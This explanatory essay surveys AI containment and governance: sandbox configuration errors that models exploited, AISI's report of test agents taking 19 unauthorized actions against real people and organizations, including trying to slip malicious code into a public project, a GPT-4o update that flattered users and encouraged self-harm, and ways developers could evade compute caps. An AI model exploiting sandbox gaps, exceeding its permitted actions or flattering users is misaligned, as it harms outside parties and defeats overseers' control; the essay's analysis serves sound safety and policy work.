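Misconfiguration may be a more common problem than sandbox escapes. Anthropic's review of its recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, but it did find configuration errors that models had used. None of these led to a break-in elsewhere. Such errors can also go unnoticed for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of the four incidents took place in January and that Anthropic did not discover it until August.

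Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks that cybersecurity tests run by default in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only permitted outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. It also asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic had also set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic that isn't specifically allowed, mostly as part of security work that began before the July disclosures.

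### What OpenAI changed

In August 2026 OpenAI announced better isolation for programs and networks, and continuous testing of both. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which gives the details, concludes that having no direct internet access "proved insufficient" where a test could reach shared internal services that might offer an indirect way out. The new rules therefore cover both direct and indirect connections.

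OpenAI now lets its research machines contact only a short list of approved destinations. High-risk work has no internet access, though it may use a service that supplies stored copies of web material. Code that a model writes for this work must run inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. Two independent sets of controls limit the virtual machine's network access, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a program from altering its own network boundary. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these programs can still reach.

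The design assumes that an attacker or a model may take over any single program, service or machine. This is close to planning for the worst case, so the plan depends less on predicting which part will fail. But a model capable enough to defeat one set of network controls may also be capable enough to defeat the other.

OpenAI also plans to use its own models regularly to look for weaknesses, and is building tools to halt tests quickly. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. These measures are meant to limit the damage when isolation fails.

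OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models while it made these changes to strengthen its research environments, and in August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. A developer that builds the same controls before training begins still has to pay for them, but it avoids stopping partway through.

In October OpenAI went further and stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now train with a stored copy of the web. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI had its own agents test the new barriers, and the agents found holes in them.

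It is much better for a developer to find such holes in a planned test than in an incident. But before training a new model, the developer can only test the sandbox with its best existing one, and the new model may be better at finding flaws. A test that finds no holes is therefore good evidence that the sandbox would hold an equally capable model, but weaker evidence that it would hold a more capable one.

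### Harm through permitted actions

Critics can object that a limit strict enough to work for any model also removes most of the model's value. An agent that can't change files can't fix a program, and one that can't contact anyone can't arrange a meeting. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would avoid many dangers but give up much of the work it might want an agent to do.

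Loosening the limits allows a model to cause harm through actions it has permission to take, which isolation can't stop. For example, a purchasing agent needs permission to approve payments, and it can use that permission to approve a fraudulent one. Least privilege removes only the permissions a task doesn't need, so a dangerous permission remains if the task requires it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided an example in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise involving seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

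In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The agents already had internet access, so they didn't need to break out of the sandbox, and none did.

These figures can't be used to estimate how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and some tasks were misconfigured so that they seemed impossible to solve by permitted means. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort. The actions still show that a working sandbox may fail to protect anyone outside it if the developer has deliberately allowed some access to the outside.

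Finer limits could have kept much of the benefit. An agent that only has to download tools could be restricted to a few approved sites and blocked from posting messages or creating accounts. Whoever sets these limits doesn't have to foresee what the agent might write in a message, but does have to work out beforehand exactly what the task needs. That is laborious for a simple task and may be impossible for an open-ended one.

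AISI had considered the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Withholding internet access would have required no such judgment. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October AISI had tightened its controls, added monitoring of tests as they run, and could resume most of its evaluations.

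### Different limits in different settings

The usefulness objection is weaker if the same limits don't have to apply everywhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes three settings. During research, the company contains the model in a sandbox. When its own staff use the model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. When customers use it, the company adds protections against misuse at scale.

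Strict limits are usually least disruptive during research, because no business is relying on the model. They also matter most during research, since testers often switch off other safeguards to see what the model can do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would attack computer systems outside its task. Adding the instructions and surrounding software used in customers' versions could cut this tendency more than 100-fold. This was only one evaluation, designed after the incident, but it suggests that a model under test may be considerably more dangerous than the same model in a finished product.

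Limiting access can also make safety tests less realistic. A model tested without internet access may do worse than it would for a real attacker, and so look safer than it is. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh this loss of realism against the danger of letting a model online. Developers can recover some of the realism with stored web pages and imitation networks, but they can't be sure how much.

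The reply works least well for a developer's own use of its models. An agent that helps build the next model is valuable because it can change the company's code and run programs on its computers, and it would need the same permissions to do serious damage there. The developer can't withhold access to the code and computers without giving up the agent's work, but it can still withhold access to the weights, require a second person to approve risky changes, and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them.

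The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving new agents narrow access at first and widening it gradually, with the option to withdraw access after a failure. The developer can fix the starting limits before training, but can't decide in advance whether to widen them, because each such decision depends on how the finished model has behaved.

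## Capping the computation used in training

A compute cap forbids the largest training runs so that the most capable models are never built. It acts earlier than sandboxes and permissions, which have to withstand whatever model a developer runs under them.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why training is easier to control than use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. A government that deletes a finished model may also be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies remain.

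### Caps and thresholds

The FLOP figures that governments have put into law so far are thresholds that only trigger duties. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that, under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. It may still train a model with a hundred times as much computation if it carries out the same duties.

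Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026 the European Commission can enforce these duties by evaluating models before release, restricting access to them, and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

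Thresholds and caps tend to need changing in opposite directions. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more developers, and pressure builds to raise it. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed US safety threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP because it could burden smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. A cap has to come down over time because better methods produce more capable models with the same computation.

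### Estimating the size of a run

The rule that gave the cost of a fine-tuning attack, six operations per weight for each token, also gives the size of a whole training run:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, also called parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

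$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This run would fall below the European threshold. Under a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the same model could train on only about 2.4 trillion tokens.

The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so a regulator with the plan can work out whether the run is legal. Some details still need rules. Many recent models use only part of the network for each token, and only the weights in that part count. Developers can also save time by using less precise arithmetic, so regulators need to decide whether a less precise operation should count as a full one.

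### A draft treaty with a cap

The most detailed proposal for a cap is a draft treaty from November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organization where Barnett also works. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and enforce these limits:

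| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Report in advance, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is any training after the first long run, and the draft treaty also counts all further training of models that predate it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and many of those had public weights. Nobody could stop people from using those with public weights, but the limit on post-training is meant to prevent large improvements to them. The coalition could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

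Scher and colleagues write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system," but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. According to the unpredictability argument, this uncertainty makes early review futile. Scher and colleagues instead see it as the reason to limit something that people can measure early.

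### Why the proposed caps differ a thousandfold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware internationally. Four of them give a specific computation threshold for a ban: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

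| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring from | Ban on clusters faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{19}$ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{20}$ FLOP per second |

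The figure of $10^{25}$ is less firm than the table suggests. Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of an "initial ceiling" that would trigger closer scrutiny, which sounds more like a threshold than a ban.

The proposed caps differ partly because nobody knows how much training computation makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They chose a figure below the level at which they expected danger with 2025 methods, with an extra margin to allow for improvements in those methods.

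The choice between these caps is also partly a choice between going back to smaller training runs and stopping at about the present size. A cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would be a step backwards, since even DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model near the leading edge in August 2025, used three times as much. A cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have left developers room to grow. However, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the largest runs had probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, and if Sacks is right about today's leading models, developers have since used up most of that room.

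The two proposals with the highest caps also limit how fast a group of connected chips may compute, which gives inspectors time to notice a developer approaching the cap. A training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP takes about 116 days at $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, and more than three years at $10^{19}$.

### Counting and inspecting the chips

Governments can enforce a cap only if they know where the chips are. Large training runs need specialized chips, which few companies can make. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors at a few factories could track most new chips from production to installation.

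Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. The MIRI draft would require anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find these chips and move them there, and would update their lists at least every 90 days.

Inspectors at declared sites could use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and repeat some of the computations a company says it has done. They could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so chips with slow connections could still run a model for customers but not train a large one efficiently.

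Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site must be to stay hidden from inspectors. The table lists their findings alongside the time such a site would need to exceed a cap, calculated from the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Hidden H100s | What is visible from outside | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
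| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s if nobody has tried to disguise it. Smaller sites are much harder to spot, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips have no traceable owner.

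A strict cap is therefore much harder to enforce than a loose one. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the $10^{24}$ cap in under two weeks but could not realistically break a cap of $10^{27}$. The MIRI draft's lower cap gives a larger safety margin against dangerous models but a smaller one against cheating.

If the chips themselves enforced the limit, governments would not have to find every site. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest chips that count their own operations and stop at a set total. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware controls and judged that this one still needs research. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide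 enough use. Until then, regulators mostly have to rely on the totals developers report.

### Splitting a run

A developer could try to evade a cap by dividing a large run into legal pieces, for example by spreading it over many small sites. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. Twenty-four such groups, with chips worth about $12 million in total, could do it in a month if they lost no time exchanging data over the internet. In practice they would lose some, but researchers are working on ways to train over slow connections.

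The draft treats chips that work together on a task as a single cluster, wherever they are, so this scheme would be illegal, but detecting it is harder. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips they may contain, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces. A skilled team might disguise the traffic, and a lower chip limit would mean inspecting many more owners.

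A developer could also train a model up to the cap and then continue in a separate run. The European law deals with this by counting cumulative computation. The MIRI draft, read literally, limits each post-training run separately, so ten runs just below $10^{23}$ FLOP would add almost another $10^{24}$. Inspectors could prevent this because they must approve every run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, but they would need to record each model's whole training history.

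Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related method called model expansion, in which a developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues training. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the computation. Unless the small model's training also counts toward the cap, the developer can get a larger model than the cap was meant to allow.

### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

Better training methods and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a fixed cap $C$ permits a model as capable as one that would have needed

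$$C \times g^{t}$$

A fixed cap on training computation allows more capable models over time, because training becomes more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. With the required computation falling by a factor of about 3 each year, the same training needed only about 1,000 H100s in 2024.

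Estimates of $g$ vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes $g$ about 2.7. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 6. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least computation.

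The most recent estimate that covers all of training, including post-training, comes from Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. His best guess is that $g$ is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He stresses that the evidence is weak, because companies often keep their training computation secret, benchmarks become too easy after a few years, and some trend lines rest on only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about 10, but its individual estimates ranged from 2 to 400, and it describes its method as quite unreliable.

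The next table applies several values of $g$ to a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

| $g$ | Equivalent after 1 year | Equivalent after 3 years | Years until equivalent to $10^{27}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 14.7 |
| 3 | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 6.3 |
| 10 | $10^{25}$ | $10^{27}$ | 3 |
| 50 | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{29}$ | 1.8 |

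By Ho's best guess, three years of progress would make up for the thousandfold difference between the strictest and loosest proposed caps. If a government adopted the strictest cap and never changed it, after three years it would allow models as capable as those the loosest cap allowed at the start.

The lowest value in the table comes from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which estimates progress from better algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed. The paper also points out that some improvements save much more computation in large runs than in small ones. In one set of experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a modern network design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Part of the measured progress may therefore have come from the growth of training runs. A cap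 would stop that growth, so it might weaken more slowly than past trends suggest.

Relying on this would be risky. The largest experiments in that paper used about $10^{18}$ FLOP, a million times less than the strictest proposed cap. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data. Developers under a cap could keep improving their data, and would have more reason to do so.

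### Lowering the cap, or slowing the research

Regulators could offset the progress by dividing the cap by $g$ each year. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition's technical head could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly compare new models with older ones on a broad set of tests. If a new model performed as well as an older one while using a tenth of the computation, the panel would lower the cap.

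But a lower cap also has to apply to smaller groups of chips. If $g$ is 10, a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP has to fall to $10^{22}$ within two years, and 16 H100s can reach that in about a week. To keep the same margin against cheating, governments would have to lower the limit above which they monitor owners from 16 H100s to a sixth of one. Even if $g$ is 3, the limit would fall to fewer than two chips, so inspectors would soon have to look for ordinary office equipment.

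This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett thinks governments need some restriction of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months.

Limiting research is a severe measure, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is normally a bad idea. Limits would also be hard to verify, because developing a new training method may not require a large building or special equipment. And once AI systems can do the research themselves, as they increasingly can, monitoring human researchers will no longer be enough.

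### Spending the computation after training

A training cap doesn't limit the computation people use to run the finished model. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the rule of thumb that raising the computation per task tenfold helps about as much as raising the training computation fivefold (a factor of $10^{0.7}$).

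Suppose a developer trains a model with $10^{24}$ FLOP and then uses 10,000 times the normal computation on each task. Its performance would be similar to that of a model trained with

$$10^{24} \times 10^{0.7 \times 4} = 10^{26.8} \text{ FLOP},$$

which is close to $10^{27}$. A developer could thus stay within the strictest cap and get results similar to those of a model near the loosest one.

According to Ord, the gain is largest on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, and many methods reach a point where more computation no longer helps. But he expected developers to keep raising that limit, and OpenAI had by then shown a model benefiting from 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model used. Hacking is a concern because an attacker can often check whether an attack has worked, so the gain there may also be large.

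Barnett notes that running a model with dangerous amounts of computation may require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. This is plausible for someone who wants to do millions of difficult tasks, but less so for someone who needs only one. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Ten thousand times as much is $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in a minute and a half at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for training. It would take longer in practice, because chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, but an unmonitored cluster could still do this much computation.

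*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares European, US and British rules and finds that none of them imposes any duty based on computation at the time of use. Limiting that computation would change what the law regulates, because the same model could be legal for one task and illegal for another. Ord suggests a lower training limit for models that have learned to benefit from long reasoning, although this would make the rule more complicated. The lower limit would also apply to a large share of new models, because leading developers now commonly train them to reason this way.

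### Building on a larger model

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, also saves computation. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the stronger model's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. Pistillo and Villalobos consider several ways of reusing an existing model and recommend that regulators account for up to about a tenfold reduction in computation.

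If regulators count only the new model's training, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could match the result of a $10^{25}$ FLOP run. The developer might then gain more by running the new model for longer on each task. Nobody has shown that these two gains multiply, but together they could use up much of a cap's safety margin even if training methods don't improve.

As a partial remedy, the MIRI draft would require anyone planning a run above $10^{22}$ FLOP to show inspectors the training data and use only approved methods. Inspectors could then refuse to let a developer copy a stronger model, but smaller runs would escape this check. A cap would also keep new, stronger models from being trained, but developers could still copy the open-weight models that exist when it starts.

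### Whether computation is a good stand-in for risk

The AI researcher Sara Hooker raised a broader objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. As Ansari summarizes her argument, the relation between training computation and risk is unstable, and more computation does not always mean more risk. A model's danger also depends on how people use it. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024, he similarly asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

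Specialized models support Hooker's objection. The largest protein model in the data filtering experiments described earlier had 3 billion weights. By the formula above, a model of that size would have to train on more than 55 trillion tokens to reach even the strictest cap. Someone could build a model with worrying knowledge of viruses without coming near the limit. Yet a much larger model that only translated poetry would be illegal unless exempted.

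The main reply is that computation can be measured early enough to act on. Al Ramiah and colleagues call it an indirect stand-in for risk, but say it lets governments intervene before uncontrollable capabilities appear. Tests for particular dangers need a trained model, and they can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn more generally, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that policymakers who demand very strong evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks.

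This reply works better for thresholds than for caps. If a model is harmless, a threshold that covers it makes the developer do some unnecessary tests and paperwork, while a cap deprives the world of the model and whatever good it would have done. The ease of measuring computation therefore doesn't justify a cap unless models above the limit are also dangerous enough, on the whole, to be worth giving up.

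Scher and colleagues support a cap on training computation because they take seriously a chance of around 10% or more that advanced AI will cause human extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny has little reason to accept the cap, even if computation could be measured better. A cap on general models is also poorly suited to preventing the development of biological weapons, because much smaller models can contain the relevant knowledge. It is better suited to limiting very capable general models, because training them has so far taken huge amounts of computation.

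### The forecast that a cap still needs

A regulator can write a cap on training computation into law before training begins, and can apply it without knowing whether a model will be good at chemistry or inclined to deceive its users. Choosing the cap does require a rough forecast of how much general ability a given amount of computation will produce. Part of this forecast is feasible, because a model's loss is fairly predictable from the amount of computation when training methods stay the same. It is much harder to judge what level of general ability is too dangerous, or how quickly the methods will improve.

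The regulator can make the task easier by setting the cap at the size of a run whose model people have already tested and used widely. The starting level then rests on experience. The regulator still has to guess $g$, and would be wise to leave a margin. If the cap is $m$ times lower than the amount of computation expected to produce a dangerous model, the margin lasts for

$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

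years. A hundredfold margin lasts a little over four years if $g$ is 3, two years if it is 10, and 14 months if it is 50. A sudden advance could use up much of it at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

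## Limiting who may use a model and releasing it in stages

A compute cap limits which models developers may train. Developers also have to decide who may use the models they do train. They can give access to a few people first, watch what happens, and then widen access or stop.

### From staff use to free downloads

| Who gets access | What they can do | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
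| The developer's own staff | Use the model inside the company, often with fewer filters | All further use |
| Customers of a product built on the model | Receive finished results, such as a software patch, without prompting the model | All further use |
| Vetted partners | Prompt the model directly, sometimes with fewer filters | All further use, one partner at a time if necessary |
| The public, through an online service | Prompt the model with the filters on | All further use, for one account or for everyone |
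| Anyone, by download | Run, alter and pass on the weights | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

Cutting off a user doesn't take back what the model has already given them, so a criminal who loses an account keeps any attack code the model wrote.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Users can also switch off any filters that came with the model.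 Theft of a model's weights has much the same effect, even if the developer never chose to release them.

A release that nobody can undo has advantages for users. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and depend on it because no company can change or withdraw it. Anthropic's customers lacked that assurance when they lost access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic responded by disabling them for every customer, although hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. A hospital whose software relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model that day.

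### GPT-2 in four stages

In 2019, OpenAI carried out the best-known staged release with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published the weights of four versions, from the smallest to the largest, over almost nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Number of weights |
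|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between stages, OpenAI searched online forums for signs of misuse and gave the larger versions to outside researchers to study. It also considered how convincing the models' text was and how soon others would build a similar model.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some people had discussed misusing the model, but they seemed to lack the skill to do much with it. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector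 also caught only about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others complained that they couldn't check its results or study the model's flaws without the weights. The delay could also work only as long as nobody else built the same thing. In August 2019, two graduates of Brown University published their own version of the largest model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

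GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but its staged release is weak evidence that staging works. Each stage introduced a more capable model, so experience with the earlier ones might not predict how people would use the next. Because OpenAI had published the weights, it couldn't see what people did with their copies. Its failure to find misuse on public forums may mean there was little, or that it happened elsewhere.

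### The restricted cybersecurity models of 2026

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview private and offered the finished model to a small group first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the arrangement on April 7, 2026. The group included 11 named partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Their task was to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and had no plans to release the model to the public.

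In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company also thought hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need such tools, far more than the 200 or so on its list.

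A week later Anthropic announced Fable 5, a public version that blocked security work an attacker could also use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Sharing a model makes it easy to move a customer between levels of access, but a member of the public who gets past Fable's filters may gain abilities that Anthropic meant only for vetted users. Anthropic understood the government's June order to be about such a bypass. The company reviewed a demonstration and thought it showed nothing that other public models couldn't do. It later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, with the government's approval.

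Anthropic has also tried giving people a model's results without access to the model. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask it to write an attack. The service reaches far more defenders than direct access does, but it doesn't help testers whose job is to attack a client's network with permission.

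Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of direct access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Investigating attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized test attacks and writing attack tools | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids |
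| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Checks | Proof of identity | Staff background checks, evidence of the team's skill | The same security controls and more, with a review involving the US government |

Members may use the models only on their own organization's systems unless they get separate approval to work for clients. Most must let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Everyone else gets public models, which block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

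OpenAI has a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) reports that on April 30 OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by August both companies required organizations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm they turn away may lose business to one they accept. A whole country's hospitals or banks may be put at a similar disadvantage, and they have no say in how an American company decides who gets access.

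### Replacing a forecast with a small trial

Before training begins, a developer can decide how many stages a release will have, how many people will join at each, how long each will last and what to watch for. It can also decide that access won't expand to the next stage unless someone approves it. That approval has to wait for evidence from the finished model, as does any decision to widen an agent's permissions.

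Staging therefore requires less foresight than a single release to everyone. The developer can let 10,000 people use the model and count the harmful cases, rather than having to predict from a training plan what 100 million people will do with it.

Suppose that those 10,000 people use it for a month and none of them causes serious harm. Let $p$ be the probability that a user causes such harm in a month, and $n$ the number of users. The chance of a month without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

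$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The bound for 10,000 users is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were that high, 100 million users would cause about 30,000 cases of serious harm in a month. The actual number could be far lower, or zero, but the trial can't rule out 30,000.

Smaller steps help. If the next stage has $k$ times as many users, the bound allows

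$$\frac{3}{n} \times kn = 3k$$

cases in it. With tenfold steps that is about 30 cases each time, however large the stages have become, and the developer can stop as soon as one appears. It takes four such steps to get from 10,000 users to 100 million.

A staged release can detect fairly common harms early, but it can't show that a very rare catastrophe won't happen. Thirty cases of account fraud may be acceptable if they reveal the problem, but even one attack that could kill thousands of people is too many. To bring the bound below one case among 100 million users, the developer would need a trial of 300 million users without a single case, which is three times the size of the planned release.

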